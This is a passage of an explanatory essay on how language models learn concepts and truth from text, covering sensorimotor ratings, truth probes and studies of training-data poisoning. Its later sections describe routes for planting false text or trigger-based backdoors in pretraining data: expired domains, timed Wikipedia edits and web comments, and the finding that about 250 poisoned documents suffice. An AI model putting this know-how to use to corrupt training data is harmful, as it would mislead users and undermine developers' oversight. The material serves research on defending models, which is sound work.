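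The team's earlier preprint, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gives correlations for individual dimensions. For how good or bad a word's meaning is, the correlations for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 exceeded 0.90. For how far people experience a thing through the foot or leg, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. For vision, it was only 0.27 for GPT-3.5 but 0.76 for GPT-4.

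People also disagree with one another, so a correlation below 1 isn't necessarily a failure. The 2025 study compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of dimensions on which there was no credible evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Training input, according to Xu and colleagues | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
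|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

This standard is fairly lenient. A model whose ratings resemble the average opinion of many writers can agree with a given person more closely than a second person does, because the second person has quirks. Passing is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the zeros are more striking.

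Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which compares concepts on several dimensions at once, because a single dimension can mislead. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles when look and taste are included. The researchers describe a gradual decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features, but the decline is less even in this analysis. For the two OpenAI models taken together, the score was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones, and about 0.21 lower for motor features. For the two Google models, both drops were a little over 0.2, with no significant difference between them. Both families were weaker on motor features, but the size of the sensory gap depended heavily on the model.

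Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor result may arise because people seldom describe movements in writing, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. More text about movement would help much more in the first case than in the second, but the ratings can't distinguish between the two.

Xu and colleagues collected the GPT ratings in mid-2023, so the models in this study are now old. Later work supports some of their findings. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models came closer to human sensory ratings, but GPT-4o rated hearing, touch and internal sensation higher than people did. Rank correlations can miss this kind of error because a model can put words in the right order while rating all of them too high.

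Some of the gap may also come from the task. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) reports that another recent study substantially improved models' sensory and motor judgments by fine-tuning them on some of the Lancaster ratings. The models may already have had relevant information and needed to learn how to express it on the rating scale. But human ratings are also testimony, so the fine-tuning also gave the models new reports about the senses.

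The most surprising result concerns abstract words, which one would expect to be easy to learn from text alone. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) gave 21 models two experiments in which people had listed the properties a concept brings to mind, and found a large and consistent gap between the models and people. Other studies it cites, however, show that models can approximate people's emotional and sensorimotor ratings. It also found features inside Google's Gemma models that correspond to sensory, social and internal-state dimensions. So a model may contain information about how people experience a concept but make little use of it unless asked about it. High scores on ratings, including those in the 2025 study, probably overstate how closely the models' use of concepts resembles ours.

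### Whether images narrow the gap

GPT-4's large improvement over GPT-3.5 on vision suggests that training on images helped. To test this, Xu and colleagues measured how closely each of the 18 dimensions is related to vision in the human ratings. Imageability, for instance, correlates with the visual dimension at 0.69, and taste at only 0.01. If images were responsible for the improvement, it should be largest on the dimensions most closely related to vision, and it was. The relation to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variance in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26 per cent in Gemini's over PaLM.

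The pattern is suggestive, but the models in each pair differ in more than whether they were trained on images. OpenAI and Google haven't published enough about the models' size, text and post-training to isolate the effect of any one factor. Gemini, which also learned from images, still agreed with people on the visual dimension less than people agreed with one another.

Another result from Xu and colleagues makes the role of images less certain. DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed comparably to GPT-4 on their ratings. They take this as support for the general pattern of strong non-sensorimotor and weaker sensorimotor results. But if DeepSeek-V3 also matches GPT-4 on the visual dimensions, better training on text can produce much of the improvement they associate with images. Training two otherwise identical models, one with pictures and one without, would test this directly.

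In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept that visual input enriches the models' concepts. They also ask how far language and sensory experience can be separated if language already encodes so much of what people perceive. For a text-only model, the answer depends largely on what people bother to write down.

### People blind from birth

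Xie and Alanwar compare a text-only model to a person born blind, who learns what animals look like largely from language. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a blind person can also touch a cat, hear a crow and ask questions, while a model learns from far more language than any person does. Xu and colleagues estimate in their preprint that GPT-3's training text is equivalent to 20,000 years of human reading.

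Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults. Participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put them in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. The correlation was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

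Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. A robin is a bird, so it has feathers and wings. Colour is harder to infer this way, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions, colour should have been the easiest feature for them, because sighted participants could label their colour piles in a word or two, such as "white" or "black and white", while their labels for the shape piles were long and varied from person to person.

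The blind participants' mistakes support this account. Thirty per cent answered that elephants have fur and 50 per cent that hippos do, a sensible guess about a mammal. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 63 per cent chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted people chose the parrot. Inference also led more than half of the blind participants to answer, correctly, that sharks have scales. Most sighted participants answered "skin", because the scales are too fine to see easily.

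Kim and colleagues acknowledge that touch offers another explanation. Blind people have felt shapes but never experienced colour, so a description of a shape may mean more to them than a description of a colour. A text-only model has no experience of either shape or colour.

Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, objected that blind people might learn animals' colours from descriptions after all, and get them wrong because the descriptions are unhelpful. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the colour that speakers mentioned most often was not the typical one. People say "white elephant" more often than "grey elephant", because there is little reason to mention the usual colour. Ostarek and colleagues add that people must also learn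 what kind of animal something is, probably from language, so inference and description are hard to separate.

This matters for models too, since pretraining rewards them for matching how often people write things. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan in which some smaller models gave "green" for bananas, apparently because people mention unusual colours more often. GPT-4 correctly gave brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. The paper also mentions an earlier experiment in which only half of the blind participants labelled bananas yellow and polar bears white. A large model can therefore do better than blind people on arbitrary colour facts, probably because it has processed so many more descriptions.

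Hauptman and colleagues tested a case where inference should work well. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Blind people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Blind participants often explained their answers by what the maker wanted to achieve, such as attracting children with bright colours.

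GPT-4 also gave more colours to objects whose function benefits from them, and its estimates correlated at about 0.5 on average with those of both groups. Its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen usually have a base color", although it had never handled one. For the differences within pairs, GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.60 with those of blind people and at a non-significant 0.23 with those of sighted people. Hauptman and colleagues take this to mean that the model and blind people learn in partly different ways. But blind and sighted people correlated at only 0.51 on the same measure, so blind people and the model could equally share a source in language. With 30 pairs, it is hard to tell which interpretation is right.

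Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained on text alone. Hauptman and colleagues say the version they used was, whereas Xu and colleagues classify GPT-4 as trained on text and images. A version that accepts only text may still have learned from pictures. If it did, its estimates don't show what text alone can teach. Studies of blind people avoid this problem, and later ones have found a similar mixture of shared knowledge and missing detail. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind and sighted people shared much of their knowledge of everyday objects and animals, and differed most about animals.

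In all these experiments, the learners depended on people who could see and who mostly described the world accurately. The phrase "white elephant" is misleading about elephants, but the learners also had a great deal of true information about them. None of the researchers replaced that information with falsehoods to see what the learners would then believe or output. The scores measure agreement with human raters or known facts and don't show how a model would respond if its sources were wrong. If every text placed Lisbon on the Baltic coast, a probe fitted to the other cities would probably place it there too.

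## Does training on contradictory text favour the truth?

A model whose training text always placed Lisbon on the Baltic coast would have no grounds for placing it anywhere else. Usually, though, the text contains both true and false versions of a claim. One web page gives the right date for a battle and another gives a wrong one, or a forum thread contains the correct solution to an equation along with several failed attempts. Ideally, training on such a mixture would favour the correct version.

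The pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true, so it does not directly favour the truth. Training can favour the truth only if true and false text differ in a way that helps the model predict what comes next.

### Where an advantage could come from

The simplest difference between true and false claims in the training text is how often they appear. Suppose 40 per cent of pages give the right date for a battle, and the other 60 per cent are spread evenly over twelve wrong dates. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right date a probability of 40 per cent and each wrong date 5 per cent. If it always picks the most probable answer, it will pick the right date, even though most pages are wrong. If all the wrong pages gave the same date, it would pick that date instead.

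Correct statements also tend to fit together. A model that has learned to multiply can predict every correct product, but it has to memorise each random wrong product separately. Predicting text and compressing it are closely related, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. The minimum description length principle says that the best account of some data is the one that minimises

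$$L(\text{rules}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{rules})$$

where the first term is the number of bits needed to write down the rules, and the second is the number needed to write down whatever the rules don't predict. Random errors make the second term large. A false rule that someone applies everywhere may cost no more than the true one.

Some sources contain more errors than others. A model could learn to rely more on encyclopedias than on gossip columns if the statements in encyclopedias better predict the rest of the text.

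### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem

Krestnikov (2026) tested the idea about consistency in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics. The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one, so correct and wrong solutions are equally frequent.

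One problem is to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, and the correct answer is 2*x* + 15. In the corpus with random errors, a wrong solution might contain a mistake in the last step and give 2*x* + 11. In the corpus with coherent errors, all the wrong solutions to problems of one type follow the same false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. That rule gives 2*x* + 5 here, and anyone who knows it can predict the wrong answer to every similar problem.

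Researchers usually measure a model's preference by pair accuracy, the proportion of pairs in which it gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one. Krestnikov shows that this can be very misleading. Suppose half the answers in the training text are correct, and the rest are divided equally and unpredictably among four wrong answers. A model that matches these frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.125 to each wrong one. Its pair accuracy is 100%, although it gives half its probability to wrong answers.

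He therefore compares the correct solution with all the wrong ones together:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)} = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 4 \times 0.125} = 0.5$$

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced, an average of twelve per problem. A model that only matches frequencies scores 50 per cent however many forms the error can take, so a higher score shows that the model favours the correct solution.

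High pair accuracy can still help users who get the model's most probable answer when the errors are scattered, just as a court benefits when lying witnesses haven't agreed on a story. The benefit disappears when the errors are consistent with one another.

### Random errors and a consistent false rule

The table gives the results for the main corpus, in per cent. The last column includes only problems whose correct and false solutions are equally long, because models tend to assign higher probability to shorter solutions.

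| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, coherent rule | Share, coherent rule, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

With 86 million parameters, the model gives the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the probability when the errors are random. That is 9 points more than it would give by matching the frequencies in its training data, whereas pair accuracy suggests an advantage of 37 points. The result was similar, at 59.4 per cent, for a model of the same size trained on a second corpus, in which each problem appears with either a correct or an incorrect solution.

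The low shares for smaller models don't show that they prefer falsehoods. Small models spread some of their probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training, which lowers the correct solution's share. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus without errors, the correct solution's share was 99.7 per cent at 86 million parameters but only 64.1 per cent at 3.5 million. This measure could therefore miss a slight preference for the truth in the small models.

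When the false solutions followed a coherent rule, models of all four sizes showed no preference for the correct solution. Its share was slightly below 50 per cent, but closer to 50 when the solutions were equally long. The models' preference then depended on frequency. The smallest model favoured the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did. By contrast, an 86-million-parameter model trained on four random errors for every correct solution still gave the correct one a share of 36.1 per cent, well above the 20 per cent that matching frequencies would give.

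The difference also appears when models write their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 per cent of test problems, compared with 35.5 per cent for models trained with coherent errors. Some of this gap probably arises because random errors are spread across different wrong answers, so the correct answer can rank first without becoming any more probable.

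Krestnikov then tried ordinary prose, taking 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and making copies in which every name changed consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Such a swap largely preserves the relations among the names, which the permutation argument relies on. After training on an equal mixture of original and altered text, models favoured the original version of new paragraphs in only 45.9 to 48.7 per cent of pairs. When each name was swapped at random, they favoured the original around 70 per cent of the time, but he draws no conclusion from this. A typical paragraph had eight altered names, which allowed so many false versions that a model that only matched frequencies would have favoured the original in nearly every pair.

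### Errors that a model can predict

The compression idea implies that models should favour the truth more strongly when the false rule is more complicated. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that added an error from a stored table to a product, and varied the size of the table. Larger tables gave the correct solution no extra advantage. At 86 million parameters, its share was 55.6 per cent with 1 entry, 51.9 per cent with 4, 52.6 per cent with 16 and 51.3 per cent with 64.

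Whether the model could predict the particular error mattered more. In another experiment, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of a table's ten entries supplied the error, a pattern that a model can learn. The correct solution's share fell to about 43–45 per cent in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, compared with about 55–57 per cent for random errors. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was close to 49 per cent.

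A share below 50 per cent doesn't establish a preference for falsehood. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution held 65.1 per cent against the one wrong solution that the pattern selected. That lead isn't clear evidence of a preference for truth either, since a model that has only partly learned the table will divide its false answers among several entries. The models may have assigned less probability to the correct arithmetic and spread their probability more widely. Krestnikov saved only ratios of probabilities before deleting the trained models, so he can't distinguish between these explanations.

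Among the single-rule corruptions, the table with only one entry did worst. It adds the same error to the first multiplication in every problem and leaves the rest of the solution correct. The 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution over this one 55.6 per cent of the time, and smaller models did so more often. The rule may do worse because it clashes with the correct arithmetic in the same solution, but Krestnikov didn't test that.

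Another of his experiments fits this explanation. He linked problems with coherent errors to checks from other areas of mathematics, which gave the false rule more chances to conflict with something the model had learned. Models favoured the correct solution in 60 to 71 per cent of pairs with the checks, and in 47 to 51 per cent without them. He measured only pair accuracy here, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a false rule could plausibly compete with the truth only in subjects where little else in the text depends on it. Other text would then be less likely to contradict false dates for an obscure battle than false multiplication.

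There are good reasons to treat all these numbers cautiously. Krestnikov is the sole author, and the paper is a preprint that first appeared in March 2026. His largest models are far smaller than commercial ones, and almost all the data is mathematics, where each problem has one correct answer and he can list the wrong ones. He has also withdrawn some of his earlier claims. The first version relied on an experiment in which pair accuracy jumped from 47 to 79 per cent when two false rules replaced one. He then found that the true answer's share of the probability had barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent, and that accuracy rose only because the two false rules split the remaining probability between them. He no longer claims that the preference for truth appears at every model size, or that models actively favour coherent errors. The title still calls truth a compression artifact, but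 he now offers compression only as an interpretation.

The negative result on coherent rules is the more reliable of the study's two findings. A single false rule produces a single wrong answer, so the errors are not split among different answers, and the result held across two corpora and two model designs. The preference against random errors is smaller and less certain, since it was clear on both corpora only at 86 million parameters.

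### Learning which sources to trust

Nothing in Krestnikov's corpora shows who wrote a solution. Real documents contain many signs of who wrote them, and *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a model can learn to use them.

They further trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about famous people, but replaced the names with meaningless aliases. Separate documents defined the aliases, and each definition began with one of two random strings that named its source. Definitions from the reliable source always agreed with the questions and answers, and those from the unreliable source always conflicted with them. For example, if the reliable source said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, a question about what xyz did had the answer "queen".

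In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without any questions. When they then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had come from the reliable source. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions. Since the source names were random strings, the model could only have learned from the first stage which source was reliable.

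The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It vanished when the source name was right only half the time. When the name was right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied on it so heavily that it learned false definitions from the usually reliable source better than true ones from the unreliable source.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't have a full explanation for the effect. The first stage may change the model so that learning a definition from the reliable source also shifts its answers to related questions. They measured the direction in which each example would change the parameters, and found that the directions for definitions and matching questions were more similar when the source was reliable. It is harder to explain why, in one test, the model did better with definitions from a new source than with those from the reliable one,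 or why the effect disappeared when the alias came after the person's name. All of the data was artificial, so it is unclear how strongly training on ordinary text teaches models to favour reliable sources.

The model also learns something narrower than reliability in the everyday sense. The reliable source gained influence because it helped predict the other training documents, which no one checked against the world. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories that seem to support one another might gain influence in the same way.

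*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), by Nitish Joshi and colleagues, proposes that models group writers with shared features into "personas" and use these to distinguish true statements from false ones. For example, if encyclopedia-style writing is mostly accurate, a model could assign higher probability to a new claim in that style, even on an unfamiliar subject. Joshi and colleagues report supporting evidence from language models and an artificial setting.

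In practice, style also affects how well a model learns. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA2 on information in different styles. It learned faster and answered more accurately when the text resembled a scientific report or a newspaper than when it resembled a novel. This was true even when the researchers phrased the test statements like a novel, so the advantage didn't come from a match between training and test. But this advantage doesn't necessarily favour the truth, because anyone can write a false claim in the style of a scientific report.

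*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models which take both text and images also have expectations about how credible particular news outlets are, and that these correlate with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses publishers. The study covers eight outlets and reports cases where the models' expectations were wrong. It treats the ratings as one contested professional standard, so agreement with them doesn't show that a model has identified the accurate outlets.

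### Truth directions

If models keep track of which statements are reliable, there should be traces of this in their activations. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for them with linear probes, the technique that researchers also use to find maps inside models. They collected activations for simple true statements and simple false ones, and looked for a direction that separated the two groups. Their simplest method subtracts one average from the other:

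$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

A statement whose activations lie further along the direction θ counts as more likely to be true. Marks and Tegmark found that such directions transferred to statements on other subjects. They also found that changing the activations affected the model's outputs, so the model uses this information. They concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of statements linearly.

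Later studies support part of this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the published results with what a classifier could achieve from wording alone. Probes fitted to comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations reached an accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.49, about chance, from wording alone. But probes fitted only to "larger than" statements did badly on "smaller than" statements. Their accuracy was 0.55 in a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.07 in a 13-billion-parameter one, where the probe almost always gave the wrong verdict.

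Negation causes a similar reversal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that in layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted to plain statements classed true negated statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same procedure worked for both plain and negated statements. An early-layer probe may be detecting, for instance, whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not".

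Researchers still disagree about how widely the directions generalise. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes fitted to simple statements worked on logical combinations and on question answering, but that consistent directions appeared only in more capable models. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Hadas Orgad and colleagues in which truth signals transferred poorly between datasets. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the statements, layers and models studied.

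Even a probe that generalises well might be measuring something other than truth. True statements are usually also common and consistent with what many people have written. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its probes may track coherence or likelihood. It also found that the direction separating false claims that people of a past era believed from claims they rejected was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. So the truth direction doesn't simply track whether people once believed a claim, but it could still track what most modern writers accept, since modern text usually describes the old beliefs as mistakes.

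### Why a model might separate true from false

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that needs no access to the world. It suggests that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page says the moon landing was a hoax, its next claim is more likely to be false too. A model can therefore predict the next claim better if it represents the first one as false.

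They built a small artificial version of this. Each training example contains two facts, such as a country's capital and a politician's nationality. With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise random answers replace both. A model that works out from the first fact which kind of example it is dealing with can lower its loss on the second. When there are very many possible answers, the saving is

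$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. Even at 99 per cent, the models learned to separate true from false examples. They memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches of training, and the separation appeared after about 7,500. When every example was true, these models didn't develop it.

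The evidence that real text has this structure is less convincing. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2 per cent were marked certainly false, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. However, these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. "The plane did not land" contains a "false" event, but the sentence may be accurate. The clustering is therefore weak evidence that false claims appear together.

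Their test on an existing model is stronger evidence. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the correct ending of a statement a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a multiple of μ<sub>true</sub> − μ<sub>false</sub> to the activations tended to raise that probability again. The model thus seems to adjust its answers to how reliable the preceding text appears, and the truth direction plays some part in this.

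In the artificial setting, however, the "true" answer for a given subject is the one that appears most often. The false answers were random, as in Krestnikov's corpora with random errors. If the training examples had consistently named the same wrong capital for a country, the procedure could not have distinguished that answer from a correct one.

### Probing a model that has learned a falsehood

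In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), including Marks, tested what happens to truth probes when a model learns something false. They further trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 artificial documents supporting a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One such claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, rather than 350 °F.

They then fitted a probe to the altered model's activations for 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, and applied it to the planted claim and the real fact. They counted the falsehood as planted only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. This happened at high rates for most kinds of claim. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, which conflict with much other knowledge.

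The probe also marked the false claim as true when Slocum and colleagues gave the model no further training and only put a persuasive case for the claim in its instructions, although such models often abandoned the claim when challenged. The probe's result can thus depend on the text the model is given as well as on what the model learned in training.

A stricter probe detected more of the difference between true and false facts. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and left 20 other facts alone. They then searched for a direction that separated true from false across all 60. On held-out facts, it still identified most of the planted falsehoods. It failed on the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended and three out of five about earlier events.

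The model may still have had some record of the truth about the other claims, or the probe may have picked up on traces of the artificial documents' wording, which expressed surprise more often than ordinary web pages do. The researchers also knew which claims were false and labelled them to fit the probe. Someone who doesn't know which parts of a corpus are false can't supply those labels.

Truth probes may still be useful when a model's answer conflicts with what it learned. According to *Not One Belief*, Orgad and colleagues found that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one, and a probe might catch that kind of error. But if the model learned the wrong baking temperature, the standard probe is likely to mark 450 °F as true and 350 °F as false.

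## How does false text get into training sets, and how much of it is enough?

Slocum and colleagues planted a false baking temperature in a model by adding 40,000 documents to its training data, which they controlled. Most people who want a model to learn something false don't have that access, so they have to publish the text on the web and hope it ends up in a training set.

A false web page usually won't end up in a training set. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, first has to find it. Software then extracts the plain text, drops menus and other page elements, removes duplicates, and discards pages that are in the wrong language or look like junk. These filters check features such as length, repetition and style but not whether the text is true, so a well-written falsehood has about the same chance of getting through as a well-written fact.

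### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues first showed that outsiders could realistically poison web-scale training data, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023). One of the two methods they described targets datasets that consist of a list of web addresses rather than the files themselves. If the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and put new content at the old address. People who download the dataset afterwards will get the new content.

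False text can also enter training sets through Wikipedia, which regularly publishes snapshots of all its articles for download. If someone changes an article just before a snapshot, the change goes into the snapshot even if another editor reverses it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia this way.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an attacker could in principle control a little under 0.3 per cent of the training data for OLMo, a model with public training data, by editing Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3 per cent of that data. But the attack would take an enormous number of well-timed edits, and Wikipedia's editors would probably notice long before the attacker had finished.

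### A comment under an article

Readers can also add text to other people's websites by commenting on them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely such a comment is to reach a training set. For a randomly chosen web page, they multiply three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{page kept})$$

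$$= 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

To get the first number, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They then replaced real comments in the stored pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran standard extraction software, which preserved 71.9 per cent of the planted comments.

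The last number comes from the filters for Dolma 3, the training data of a newer OLMo model. Rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8 per cent of the pages. Of those, 40.4 per cent passed the language filters, and 47.1 per cent of the remainder passed a quality filter, which leaves 5.5 per cent of the original pages. Together with the earlier numbers, this makes the overall chance of inclusion about 0.13 per cent, or one page in 740.

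The filters rejected most pages for reasons that had little to do with the planted text. Pages with their original comments got through 7.2 per cent of the time, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from replacing the comments. A page with a planted comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia still scored far above the quality threshold. Rewording comments over several rounds to get them past the filters didn't significantly improve their chances, as one would expect if the filters score the page as a whole.

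Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia, which accounts for 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison makes the attack sound larger than it is, because a page counts as one poisoned document even if the planted comment is a single line at the bottom, whereas a Wikipedia article is Wikipedia's text throughout. The attacker would also have to comment on every page that has comments to reach 0.13 per cent.

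Many of those pages also require an account. In a separate count of comment platforms, Graf and colleagues found that about 23 per cent of pages with comments let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages and the other probabilities stayed the same, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03 per cent. Websites may also block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of comment software, to avoid harming real sites. AI companies may also crawl and filter the web differently.

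The same method can rule out adverts as a route into training sets. Companies pay advertising networks to put text and pictures on millions of pages, but browsers usually load adverts after the page itself, and Common Crawl stores only the page. Graf and colleagues didn't find a single text advert among more than a million advertising slots in the archive.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent of the documents, while strings of random characters survived in only 1.2 per cent. In poison designed to produce harmful answers after a trigger, the answers survived in 70 per cent of documents but the trigger in only 6.7 per cent. Rewriting therefore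 removes most of the triggers that backdoors need but keeps most false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning.

### 250 documents

The effect of false text in a training set depends partly on how much there is, which researchers used to measure as a share of all training tokens. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters and replaced 0.1 per cent of the training data with poisoned text. Three of their four attacks were backdoors. The simplest taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It still worked after post-training, and in some models it worked on every prompt. It worked even when only 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned. A backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests didn't measurably survive post-training.

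The fourth attack had no trigger. The planted text was conversations in which an assistant made false comparisons, such as saying that California is larger than Texas, or always preferred one product to another. After post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California and supported this with invented areas for both states.

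Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1 per cent always meant 100 million tokens of poison. Their results therefore can't show whether the share of poisoned text matters or the amount. The difference is important because larger models usually get more training data, so an attacker who needs a fixed share has to publish more text to affect each new generation of models. An attacker who needs only a fixed amount can publish the same quantity each time and has more places to hide it.

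Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran an experiment to separate the two. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. To test whether a model had learned the backdoor, they gave it the openings of new texts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and in this experiment an increase of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text.

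With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work. With 250, it worked at every size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the dose was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

of the training data. For the smallest it was about 0.0035 per cent. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text, and this didn't protect it.

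Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia switch from English to German. The pattern also appeared when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to make the same switch. The backdoor took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The paper's title is broader than its results. All the backdoors taught fairly simple behaviours, and 13 billion parameters is small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in particular situations, might need more data. Still, within the range they tested, 72 separately trained models provide strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

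### How later training weakens a backdoor

Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text and found that the German backdoor faded slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but three runs were too few to reveal a pattern. In another run, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of further training, so each equal drop took several times as much training as the one before. Removing the backdoor with clean text alone might therefore take a very long time.

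Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and about 100 examples reduced it to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

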